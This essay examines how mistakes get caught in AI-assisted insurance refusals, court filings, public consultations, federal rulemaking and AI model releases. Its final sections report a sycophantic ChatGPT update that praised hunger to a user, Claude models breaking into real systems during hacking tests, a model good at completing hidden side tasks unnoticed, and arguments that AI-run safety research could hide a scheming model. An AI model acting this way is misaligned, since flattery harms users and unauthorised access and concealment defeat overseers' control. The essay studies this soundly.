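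In Texas, about 62 per cent of requests got approval at first, and 84 per cent after a physician had reviewed the refusals, according to a Washington Post report cited in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. If physicians reviewed all the initial refusals, they reversed 22 out of every 38, or 58 per cent. That would be slightly better evidence than an appeal rate, because it would not depend on which patients appealed. But if the physicians work for a contractor that earns money from refusals, they may let some wrong ones stand. The figures also cover only one state over a short period.

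The first study of WISeR's effects found that patients in the six trial states had 15 per cent fewer steroid injections for back pain than expected in the first half of 2026, and nearly 20 per cent fewer of the other treatments studied. The gap was widest in the first three months. Researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota used electronic health records to compare these states with the rest of the country. *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026) quotes the lead author, Hannah Neprash, as saying that the researchers can't yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary".

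Some of the drop may come from doctors who have stopped submitting requests. Michael Barnett, who co-wrote the paper, thinks doctors may be adapting quickly to the new system. If a doctor decides that an injection isn't worth the paperwork and never requests it, there is no refusal to appeal. The contractor's record would show no errors in these cases, even if some of the patients needed the treatment.

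For now, WISeR's future depends on Congress. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering its repeal. Some lawmakers may try again to repeal it through the next spending bill, since the current funding law expires on 11 December.

### What a random sample would add

The number of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 8 to 998, and reviewing a random sample of the unappealed ones would narrow that range. Suppose independent doctors review 200 of the 990 unappealed refusals and find that 30, or 15 per cent, were wrong. At that rate, about 149 of the 990 were wrong, and adding the 8 found on appeal makes 157. The sample could by chance have a somewhat higher or lower share of wrong refusals than the rest, so the true share among all 990 is probably between 10 and 20 per cent. That would put the total between about 107 and 206.

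The sample works because patients don't influence which files the doctors read. It also doesn't need to be larger for a larger insurer, since 200 files give almost the same precision for a million refusals as for a thousand. A second sample, drawn from the approvals, would help estimate how many were wrong, which appeals can't reveal.

For a 2022 report, reviewers from the US health department's inspector general examined a random sample of 250 prior authorisation requests that large Medicare Advantage insurers had refused during one week in June 2019. They found that 13 per cent of the requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should have approved them. In 2019, members appealed 7.5 per cent of refusals and won more than 80 per cent of those appeals. From the appeal figures alone, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 6 to about 99 per cent, depending on how many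 of the unappealed refusals were wrong.

The sample shows that the insurers were right much more often than their record on appeal suggests. But 13 per cent of several million refusals a year is still hundreds of thousands of patients. The result is also from 2019, before the recent spread of AI in insurance, so it is weak evidence about today's systems.

Reviewers can tell from the files whether a refusal followed the rules, but not what the treatment would have done for the patient. An insurer could find out by approving a random selection of borderline requests and comparing those patients' health with that of similar patients it refused. Neither method covers patients whose doctors never sent a request. To learn how they fared under WISeR, researchers would have to compare pain, disability and later hospital stays among patients in the six trial states with the same outcomes elsewhere,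 as they have already done for the number of treatments.

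## AI-written court filings and public comments

Contesting a false debt or a refused insurance claim takes time and some skill at writing, which is probably one reason so few people do it. Generative AI has made the writing much easier. It has also introduced references to nonexistent sources into court papers and official reports, and it may be causing courts and agencies to receive more complaints than they can handle.

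### Invented citations

By 23 November 2026, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, had identified 2,334 court cases involving material that AI had made up (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most of it consists of citations to judgments that don't exist. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he normally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. His count therefore leaves out fakes that nobody noticed and ones that a judge noticed but didn't mention. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

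Quarterly case counts seem to be falling. Charlotin's database has 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth, and he mainly credits better AI models. But some of the fall may reflect delays in adding cases. The database now has 944 cases from earlier years, but it held only about 712 around the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. Charlotin has apparently added more than 200 older cases since then, so the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too.

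He doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered". He has a point, at least about the fakes that judges catch, since American federal trial courts alone receive roughly 250,000 civil suits a year, excluding those filed by prisoners.

### A brief, a ruling and a consultant's report

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury. On 1 March 2023 his lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six judgments ChatGPT had invented. Two weeks later the airline's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases it cited. The judge, Kevin Castel, ordered the passenger's lawyers to produce them, and in April they submitted copies that ChatGPT had also written. On 22 June, Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

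Detecting the fake citations took 14 of those days and correcting them took the other 99, mostly because the lawyers stood by the citations instead of withdrawing them in March. Castel also dismissed the passenger's claim that day because it was filed too late, so the brief was wrong on the law as well.

Larger fines have not stopped lawyers from filing false AI-generated citations. In 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a lawyer from an insurance case over false citations in three filings and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. Prosecutors make the same mistake. Johnson (2026) reports in *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* that a California appeals court decided to appoint a judge to investigate AI errors in four criminal cases.

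Judges have also issued rulings with AI errors. On 30 June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. On 22 July a lawyer for the company wrote to him that the ruling misstated the outcomes of several cases and quoted words that did not appear in them. Neals withdrew the ruling the next day. He later told a senator that an intern had used ChatGPT without permission, and that the draft had gone out before the usual checks.

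In a Georgia divorce case, the judge signed an order containing false citations that the husband's lawyer had drafted. The wife pointed out the citations on appeal, and the appeals court threw out the order in 2025. Ars Technica's *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* quotes John Browning, a former appeals judge, who expects more such cases because busy judges often rely on lawyers to draft their orders.

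The third example is a report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for the Australian government for about A$440,000. It reviewed the automated system that penalises jobseekers who break the conditions of their benefits. The government published the report on 4 July 2025. Chris Rudge, a law academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited one of his colleagues with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He found more false references and told the press, which reported them in late August. The report also contained an invented quotation attributed to the ruling in Deanna Amato's Robodebt case.

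The government published a corrected version on 3 October, 91 days after the first, which disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model. Deloitte gave a partial refund, which *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* (Chen, 2026) also mentions. The recommendations stayed the same. They may well have been sound, but correcting the references did not test whether they were.

A dispute over another Deloitte report, for the city council in Wellington, New Zealand, is about its figures. The mayor, Andrew Little, says the report counted some staff twice and overstated spending by $21.5 million (Cross, 2026, *Wellington Council's $435K Deloitte Report Had AI Writing*). He also says AI wrote large parts of the report, but a person can easily count staff twice without AI.

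### Why people catch false citations

A lawyer can damage the other side's whole argument by finding an invented case in its brief, and the search takes a few minutes. Court records are increasingly open to everyone, and Hicks describes free tools that check citations against them. The search also gives a clear answer about whether a judgment exists. Working out whether a real judgment supports the argument takes much longer, and two competent lawyers may disagree. Rudge had no opponent, but he knew the field well enough to recognise a book that was out of place.

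Even simple errors can go unnoticed when there is no opponent. If someone sues over a debt and the debtor doesn't respond, the court can grant a default judgment based only on the creditor's papers. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 default judgments granted by a Los Angeles court in debt cases. They found that 4 per cent of the cases had defects serious enough that the court should have refused judgment, 10 per cent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32 per cent had errors that needed correcting before judgment. They did not attribute the errors to AI. A debtor with a lawyer could have found many of them in the court's own files.

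### More lawsuits without lawyers

Two studies of American federal courts, using much of the same data, find a sharp rise in the number of people suing without a lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, count cases in which at least one side has no lawyer, leaving out prisoners' cases. Such cases made up about 11 per cent of civil cases for two decades and 16.8 per cent in the 2025 financial year. Their number rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, almost entirely because more plaintiffs sued without a lawyer. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, counts only plaintiffs without lawyers and finds that their share reached 22.3 per cent in the last quarter of that year.

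Each case also produces more paperwork. In cases where at least one side had no lawyer, courts logged an average of 23.3 entries in the first 180 days by the second quarter of 2025, up from 16.9 before ChatGPT. The number of cases also grew, so total entries per court rose by 158 per cent. Cases with lawyers on both sides also generated more entries, perhaps because lawyers use AI too.

So far, the cases have taken about as long as before. By Little's law, if filings rise by nearly 80 per cent and the average duration stays the same, the number of pending cases will eventually rise by the same proportion.

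Reports of similar growth at other public bodies rest on weaker evidence. Chen reports that complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had risen fivefold by September 2026 and attributes this to AI, but one can't tell from a count of complaints who or what wrote them. *AI-assisted emails to council adding to 'volume and complexity' of staff workload* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Newport City Council in Wales describes a growing "wave" of AI-assisted complaints, though this is the impression of people who handle the complaints rather than a measurement.

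### How much of the growth comes from AI

The rise in federal lawsuits is well measured, but neither study claims to prove that AI caused it. Shah and Levy have three main pieces of evidence:

- The share was stable for about twenty years and rose only after ChatGPT appeared.
- It rose most for cases that depend on telling a clear story in a standard format, such as civil rights complaints, and hardly at all for patents and other specialist fields.
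- A commercial AI detector flagged 1 per cent of a sample of complaints from 2023 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026. The sample included complaints written by lawyers.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that nobody had tested the detector's accuracy on legal text. This is a fair criticism of the research Shah and Levy cite, but they also ran the detector on 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and it flagged only one, so false alarms probably don't explain the 18 per cent. The response also says Shah and Levy ignored other causes, such as the economy. However, the share of people without lawyers barely moved during the 2008 financial crisis, so anyone who blames the economy would need to explain why this time was different.

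Detectors can still mislead. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes one that flagged from 10 to 98 per cent of the same Santa Clara County complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers then calibrated their method on filings from Charlotin's database, where AI use was fairly certain, and found signs of AI in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined.

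Cohen-Sasson's figures allow a rough estimate of how much AI drafting could explain the growth in cases filed without lawyers. Plaintiffs without lawyers filed an average of 6,423 cases a quarter after ChatGPT's release, up from 4,152, so the increase makes up about 35 per cent of the later cases. In the two large categories he examined closely, the share of freely written complaints with signs of AI rose by 13.9 percentage points. Even if nobody would have filed those complaints without AI, they would account for well under half of the growth. The rest may have other causes, or the method may miss a lot of AI use. It can't detect someone who learns from a chatbot that she has a claim and then fills in the court's standard form herself.

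AI is probably a major cause of the growth, given the timing and the types of case, but nobody can yet say how much of the growth would have happened without it.

### Are the extra cases any good?

Shah and Levy find little sign that results got worse, as they should have if AI mainly helped people file hopeless cases. Among cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed 63 per cent, compared with 60 per cent before, while the share that settled rose from about 20 to 23 per cent. With so many more cases, the number of settlements grew from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900. Some of the people who settled presumably had valid complaints they would not otherwise have brought.

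In Cohen-Sasson's less encouraging comparison, courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of complaints with signs of AI and 53.6 per cent of similar ones without. The AI-flagged complaints cited more law, but the plaintiffs who filed them were no more likely to win. They were also more often first-time plaintiffs, who may make mistakes that a chatbot doesn't warn them about. The two findings are compatible, because AI could help people file many reasonable cases while those who rely on it most still do worse than others.

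More complaints could also make appeals a better source of information about how often decisions are wrong. If AI helped patients and doctors appeal half of all Medicare Advantage refusals instead of 11.5 per cent, the range of possible error rates would shrink from 88.5 percentage points to 50, as long as insurers could still review each appeal properly.

### The 20,000 emails about gas heaters

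In a public consultation, an agency asks outsiders to point out mistakes before it decides. The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, spent almost two years on rules to shift sales from gas heaters to electric ones. Manufacturers would have paid a fee on each gas heater. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

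The South Coast Air Quality Management District in Southern California usually gets fewer than ten comments on a proposal. It received more than 20,000 opposing one set of proposed rules, and its board rejected them by seven votes to five on 6 June 2025. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a *Los Angeles Times* report republished by Government Technology, later used public records requests to trace the emails to CiviClick, a company that sells AI-powered campaigning software. Matt Klink, a consultant at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility, had hired CiviClick and publicly took credit for the campaign.

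The agency's staff had become suspicious of the emails, one of which thanked the agency's director for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Only five replied. Two had sent their emails, and three knew nothing about them. As with insurance appeals, the people who responded may not resemble the rest. Between 3 and 170 of the 172 emails could have been sent without the supposed sender's knowledge.

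AI's role in this campaign is only alleged. CiviClick says it didn't use AI for it, though the company offers AI tools that personalise messages. Officials often recognise fake campaigns by their identical wording, so such tools would make these campaigns harder to spot.

The emails may not have decided the vote either. People at the agency told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced it. But a federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue, nearly 40 local governments objected, and many residents who spoke at the meeting worried about the cost. The board sent the proposals back to a committee. No prosecutor had opened a formal investigation by the time Takemura wrote, months after the vote.

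The British health department did better with a 2023 consultation on smoking and vaping. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) reports that the department received 118,756 responses and classed more than 90,000 as fraudulent. Of the remaining responses, 79.6 per cent supported the plans for disposable vapes. If every fraudulent response had opposed the plans, counting those responses would have cut support to about 19 per cent. The department excluded the fraudulent responses from its analysis, according to *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’* (Bowthorpe, 2026). Despite that headline, the bots mostly answered multiple-choice questions, which a simple script can do without modern AI.

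AI could also help people who have something useful to say. Arsenault and Kreps (2026) note in *Whose voice counts?* that well-funded groups with specialist knowledge have long dominated American consultations. Chatbots can explain a dense proposal to everyone else, although those groups may make better use of them. Agencies including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention have begun to use AI to sort the comments. Former officials quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* warn that courts might overturn the resulting rules.

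### What happens when a court nears capacity

A court can often absorb extra cases for a while and then slow down abruptly. Suppose a judge can finish an average of 10 cases a month. Cases arrive at random, some take much longer than others, and each waits its turn. A standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from filing to decision, in months:

1 / (cases the judge can finish per month − cases arriving per month)

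| Cases arriving per month | Judge's time in use | Average months to decision | Average cases pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 | 99 |

Going from eight cases a month to nine doubles the delay, and going from nine to 9.5 doubles it again. This happens because cases come in bunches, and the less spare time a judge has, the more of one bunch is left when the next arrives. If 11 cases arrive each month, one more than the judge can decide, the backlog grows by one case every month.

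Longer filings also increase delays. If a judge receives 9 cases a month and can finish 10, the average delay is one month. If each case takes 10 per cent more work, the judge can finish only about 9.1 a month, and the average delay rises to eleven months.

Federal courts don't yet show this pattern, even though civil cases overall are up about 14 per cent from the years before ChatGPT. The courts may have had time to spare, or judges may be spending less time on each case. Much of a lawsuit's length also depends on fixed deadlines and the parties themselves, which aren't in the example. But federal courts can't easily add capacity, because only Congress can create more permanent judgeships. Some state courts are probably closer to the limit. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that some judges handle more than 100 cases in a morning.

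Delays in a busy court are as sensitive to small reductions in work as to small increases. If AI cut the work per case by 10 per cent, the judge with 9 new cases a month could finish 11.1, and the average delay would fall from a month to about two weeks. In Worledge and colleagues' tests, an AI assistant that pointed reviewers to the relevant documents cut the time for some checks by up to 34 per cent and errors by up to 62 per cent. The largest gains came in checks that required a lot of searching through documents, so gains are likely to be smaller when a judge has to weigh conflicting evidence.

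## Regulations drafted with AI: effects that take years to appear

In January 2026 the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation (DOT) planned to use Google's AI model Gemini to write regulations. Opponents can find a legal defect in a new rule within months. But if the rule sets a safety threshold wrongly, the main evidence is a change in the number of accidents, which can take decades to appear.

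### A draft in 20 minutes

ProPublica relied on department records and interviews with six employees. In December 2025 more than 100 staff attended a demonstration of the plan. The presenter asked the audience for a topic, typed keywords into Gemini and got something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. An agency uses this document to announce and explain a rule it wants to make. One employee recalled that the text of the rule itself seemed to be missing. The presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work and staff could do the rest.

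The main aim was speed. Gregory Zerzan, the department's top lawyer, told a meeting in January that "we want good enough" and "we're flooding the zone". He wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and thought Gemini's part should take no more than 20 minutes. The department's AI strategy, in *Part I-AI Use Case Strategic Alignment*, also proposes using AI to find outdated rules and sort public comments, and says "AI-assisted rulemaking" will give innovators a faster path to market.

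Staff objected that rule-writers need to know the subject, the statutes and the case law, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits or deaths. One called the plan "wildly irresponsible". Mike Horton, formerly the department's acting chief AI officer, compared Gemini to a high school intern. Under the plan, staff would catch Gemini's errors, but the department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since Trump returned to office.

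The presenter also called most of the text in these documents' preambles "word salad". The preamble is where an agency gives its reasons and answers the public's objections. Judges read it when someone challenges the rule, and they can strike down a sensible rule because its preamble was careless.

### What the department has issued since

Nobody has publicly identified a DOT rule that AI drafted. ProPublica's sources knew of an unpublished one from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but the article doesn't say what it covers. Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) summarises a paper by the law professor Bridget Dooling. She explains that people who might challenge the use of AI don't know which rules to challenge, because agencies don't disclose which ones they wrote with AI and readers often can't tell.

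The flood of rules has not appeared so far. In its *Deregulatory Review*, the Eno Center for Transportation, a think tank, counted 127 DOT proposals in Trump's first year back in office. It classed 80 as deregulatory because they contained words such as "repeal" or "burden". In the next six months, which began just after the Gemini demonstration, it found only 12 deregulatory proposals. These made up at least 45 per cent of all proposals, so the total was at most about 27. More drafts may be waiting for review, and both counts exclude the FAA, the only part of the department known to have used AI for a rule.

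An August 2026 AI policy from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) requires a qualified employee to check any AI results that go into a final document. The department deletes prompts and outputs after seven days, although staff must first save anything that counts as an official record. The humanities grantees won their case partly because Justin Fox's question to ChatGPT and its answers had survived. Any prompt that department staff don't save as a record will be deleted long before a court asks for it.

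### Repeal with SweetREX

Other agencies also show evidence of AI-led repeal. In *FAR from the APA*, the Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for stronger regulation, describes SweetREX, a tool that runs mainly on Gemini and is named after its creator, an economics undergraduate. DOGE used it to review more than 1,000 sections of the housing department's regulations, and reportedly to write all the deregulations at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Staff who disagreed with a recommendation had to justify their disagreement in writing. The Treasury has reported a similar tool, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

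If staff must write a justification when they reject the tool's advice to repeal a rule, but not when they accept it, the process favours repeal because accepting takes less work. A safety rule that works well can also look unnecessary, because nobody can list the accidents it prevented.

### One rule from draft to accident record

Some trucks, such as those carrying dangerous goods, generally have to stop at every railway crossing. One proposal that Eno lists would let them cross without stopping at crossings with active warning devices, such as flashing lights. There is no evidence that AI drafted the proposal, but it shows how long each kind of error in a safety rule can last.

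| Stage | Usual length | Errors it can catch | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Months or years (30 days is the AI target) | False citations, missing text | Department staff |
| White House review | Up to 90 days | Conflicts with other policies, weak cost estimates | White House and other agencies |
| Public comment | 30 to 60 days | Costs to industry, practical problems | Hauliers, railways, safety groups |
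| Court challenge | 60 days to file, often a year or more to decide | Lack of authority, skipped steps, poor reasons | Opponents and judges |
| Compliance | Immediate for a relaxed rule, years for new equipment | Unclear or unworkable requirements | Drivers and inspectors |
| Accident record | Years or decades | A wrong safety threshold | Statisticians, if they look |

The 90-day limit comes from a 1993 executive order, which also recommends at least 60 days for comments. The 60-day filing limit is set by statute for most trucking rules. Reaching a final rule usually takes much longer than these limits, because the agency has to analyse the evidence and respond to the comments. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules and found that they had taken about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14.

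Public comment can catch a mistaken repeal. When the Federal Highway Administration proposed deleting supposedly obsolete requirements about geodetic markers, which surveyors use as reference points, it received over 300 comments. Eno takes this as a sign that the change mattered more than the agency had let on. But the White House has encouraged agencies to use a "good cause" exemption to skip public comment when they repeal rules they consider unlawful.

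A court could also catch a bad threshold if the agency had ignored good evidence against it. But judges don't estimate the number of collisions themselves, and the evidence may not exist until drivers have followed the new rule for years. By then the 60 days will be long over, and anyone who wants the old rule back will generally have to ask the department to start again.

Compliance is quick for the crossing rule, because drivers only have to stop making the stop at crossings. Rules about equipment take longer. In 2008 Congress ordered a rule to help drivers see behind their cars. The department finished it in 2014, and it required reversing cameras in all new cars from May 2018. Millions of older cars without cameras were still on the road, so the full effect on accidents was many more years away.

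### When a 10 per cent rise becomes visible

Suppose trucks and trains have 20 serious collisions a year at these crossings, and the new rule raises the true rate by 10 per cent, to 22. The yearly count also varies by chance. If collisions happen independently, its standard deviation, a measure of the typical variation, is the square root of the average:

√20 ≈ 4.5

Anything from 16 to 24 collisions would be an ordinary year under the old rule, so nobody would notice two more.

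Counting over several years helps, because the extra collisions add up faster than the random variation does. After n years there are 2n extra collisions on average, while the standard deviation of the total is √(20n). By a common convention, a rise stands out from chance once it exceeds two standard deviations:

2n = 2√(20n)

n = 20

So the rise takes 20 years to stand out, and by then it has caused 40 extra collisions. Even then, statisticians would have only about a 50 per cent chance of detecting it, because a run of good luck could keep the count below the threshold. They would need about 40 years for an 80 per cent chance.

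This assumes they know that the old rate was exactly 20. In practice they would have to estimate it from past records. With ten years of records, the standard deviation of that estimate is √(20/10), or about 1.4. A rise of 2 is then only about 1.4 standard deviations, and it will probably never stand out, however long they keep counting.

With a known old rate, the general formula is

years = 4 / (accidents per year × rise²)

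where the rise is a fraction, such as 0.1 for 10 per cent.

| Accidents per year | Rise | Time to stand out |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 20 years |
| 20 | 50% | 10 months |
| 200 | 10% | 2 years |
| 2,000 | 10% | 10 weeks |

The harm from a disastrous rule, or from a slightly bad rule about something common, would therefore show up within a year or so. The errors that last are those that make rare accidents slightly more common. Near misses are more frequent than accidents, so they can sometimes give researchers an earlier hint.

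Checking many rules at once also produces false alarms. If the department adopted all 80 of its deregulatory proposals, each concerned a different type of accident, and none caused harm, about two would still be followed by a rise in accidents of more than two standard deviations by chance.

### Why the accident count can mislead

Collisions also rise and fall over 20 years for reasons other than the rule. If traffic grows by 1 per cent a year, collisions could rise by 10 per cent in a decade without any change in the rules. If better brakes prevent a tenth of collisions, the 22 a year fall back to about 20 and the new rule looks harmless. Measuring the rule's effect requires knowing how many collisions there would have been under the old rule, which nobody can observe. A federal rule usually starts everywhere on the same day, so few places still have the old rule for comparison.

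A single terrible crash could give a much faster signal. If a tanker hits a train at a crossing where the lights had failed, investigators may conclude that the driver would have seen the train if he had stopped. That finding is simple to understand and could easily lead the department to restore the old rule. But this would be a mistake if the new rule prevents more crashes than it causes, since trucks that stop at crossings can be hit from behind. Investigators can study the train collisions that the new rule causes but not the rear-end collisions it prevents, so the feedback is one-sided.

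### The case for drafting rules faster

Some old rules clearly should be repealed. Eno found DOT regulations for programmes that had received no federal money in more than a decade, including one from 1974 for building bridges over federal dams. An AI model could easily search for such rules, and a mistake would usually do little harm. Treating safety rules the same way is riskier. The department has also withdrawn a plan to protect transit workers from fatigue, and in June 2026 it proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, as Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports. There is no evidence that AI drafted either decision.

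Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, argue that officials should compare AI with human administrators, who also make serious mistakes, rather than with perfection. They cite research suggesting that machine learning could help environmental inspectors find up to 600 per cent more violators of water pollution rules. Comparing AI with humans is fair, but it is much easier to do for inspections than for regulations. An inspector who visits a factory soon finds out whether it was breaking the rules. Comparing crossing rules written by people with those written by Gemini would require accident data that may never be good enough.

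They also argue that automated rulemaking could be more accountable, because a machine-learning system needs a mathematically precise goal. That was a reasonable point about the predictive systems of 2022, but it doesn't apply to Gemini, which can draft a rule from a few keywords.

Even if AI makes fewer mistakes per rule than people do, faster drafting could leave more mistakes in force, as it did in the imaginary office that brought in AI. That office corrected its errors after six months, but a wrong safety threshold can last for decades.

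Slow rulemaking also has drawbacks. Caputo (2026) notes in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that regulators took three years to change one number, the national limit on fine-particle air pollution, and had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page preamble. He thinks AI could help agencies get through such material and help courts and the public check the reasoning.

It is less clear that drafting delays most rules. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules for flying drones beyond the operator's sight, and the final version was still under federal review on 3 December 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). In 2021 Congress ordered a rule requiring automatic emergency brakes on heavy trucks. The U.S. Department of Transportation published a complete draft in 2023 and estimated that the rule would save 155 lives a year, but still listed it as unfinished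 in a regulatory plan from Trump's second term.

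## AI developers' decisions about their own models

AI developers regularly decide whether a new model is ready for release. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and began withdrawing it four days later. If a developer wrongly judged that a very capable model wouldn't cause a catastrophe, the mistake would be much harder to correct, because the first clear evidence of it could be the catastrophe itself. Developers now base such judgements partly on research done by AI.

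### The update that flattered users

About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT when OpenAI updated its underlying model, GPT-4o, in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates such a model. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

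Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests, asked expert staff to try the new version and gave it to a small number of users. The test results were mostly good, and the users seemed to like it. Some of the experts said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify flattery as the problem, and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI released the new version because of the good results, despite the experts' concerns, and later said this was "the wrong call".

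The update reached users on 24 and 25 April, a Thursday and Friday, and complaints soon followed. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes an exchange in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT's reply included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". By Sunday OpenAI had decided something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) noted at the time that several journalists had contacted him about the story by Wednesday.

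OpenAI admitted in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The trial with users was a poor check on this mistake because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had also used in training the model. A model trained to win approval will tend to get good ratings whether or not its answers have improved.

The public complaints were more independent. Someone who reads a stranger's conversation has no reason to enjoy the flattery in it, and can more easily see that the advice is bad. It isn't clear how much the complaints mattered, though, because OpenAI was also watching its own data that weekend. The complaints showed which update was at fault, but not which change within it caused the problem. OpenAI didn't need to know that to reverse the update, because it still had the old model and could restore it,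 much as the exam boards already had the teachers' grades to fall back on.

The company promised to test for flattery and to let problems such as deception block a release even when users like the new version. It also accepted that its tests will miss some problems and that real-world use will reveal some of the subtler ones. Finding problems after release is reasonable when they concern a model's tone, since a few days of bad answers usually do limited harm.

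### Judging that a model is safe

Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) describes the tests behind the release of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. One of the main tests of alignment, which means roughly that a model behaves as its developers intend, is an automated audit. According to *Alignment is not solved*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, one AI model receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to provoke the tested model into misbehaving. Another model then scores the conversation. The researcher calls this "very imperfect" but the best measure available.

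Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on the audit than Claude Opus 5 and better than the older Mythos 5. Anthropic's monitoring of the model's use inside the company found no long-term deception. But Mythos 5.1 was also among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing hidden side tasks unnoticed, so this finding is less reassuring than it would be for a weaker model.

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating because some recent incidents had made the company less certain.

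In three incidents, Claude models got into real computer systems without permission during tests of their hacking skills. A misconfigured test environment had given them internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company found these cases by having AI search roughly 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, Anthropic discovered that the search had missed a set of them, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The gap came to light only because Anthropic was preparing to show the files to someone else. This doesn't show that a human search would have been better, since people would have struggled to read 141,000 transcripts in the same time.

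Outside checks of this kind are only partly independent. METR (2026) used both Anthropic's own documents and METR's measurements to review the company's report on the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a critical review, says that outside testers had only days with that model and that most of the published evaluation was "Claude evaluating Claude". Anthropic had also used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* notes that the company acknowledged a misaligned model could exploit this but found no evidence of harm.

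A rating of "low" is also very hard to check afterwards. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe within a year is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. A year without a catastrophe is 99 per cent likely in the first case and 99.9 per cent likely in the second, so it provides almost no evidence about which estimate is right, even though one risk is ten times the other.

### The argument that AI safety research could mislead

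In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, argue that developers who hand alignment research to AI could become confident that a dangerous model is safe. They imagine each generation of AI helping to produce the evidence that the next one is safe. That evidence feeds into an overall estimate of the chance that the new model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden objective. They assume that the AI doing the research is not scheming, so the problem could arise without sabotage.

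Nobody can measure the safety of a very capable model directly, because a developer can't give it a real opportunity to cause a disaster and see what it does. Researchers have to use proxies instead, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model, and experiments on weaker models. Someone must then judge what a good result on a proxy implies about how the model will behave when the stakes are real. Experts disagree about such questions, and they can all be wrong. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, although they had no good evidence for it.

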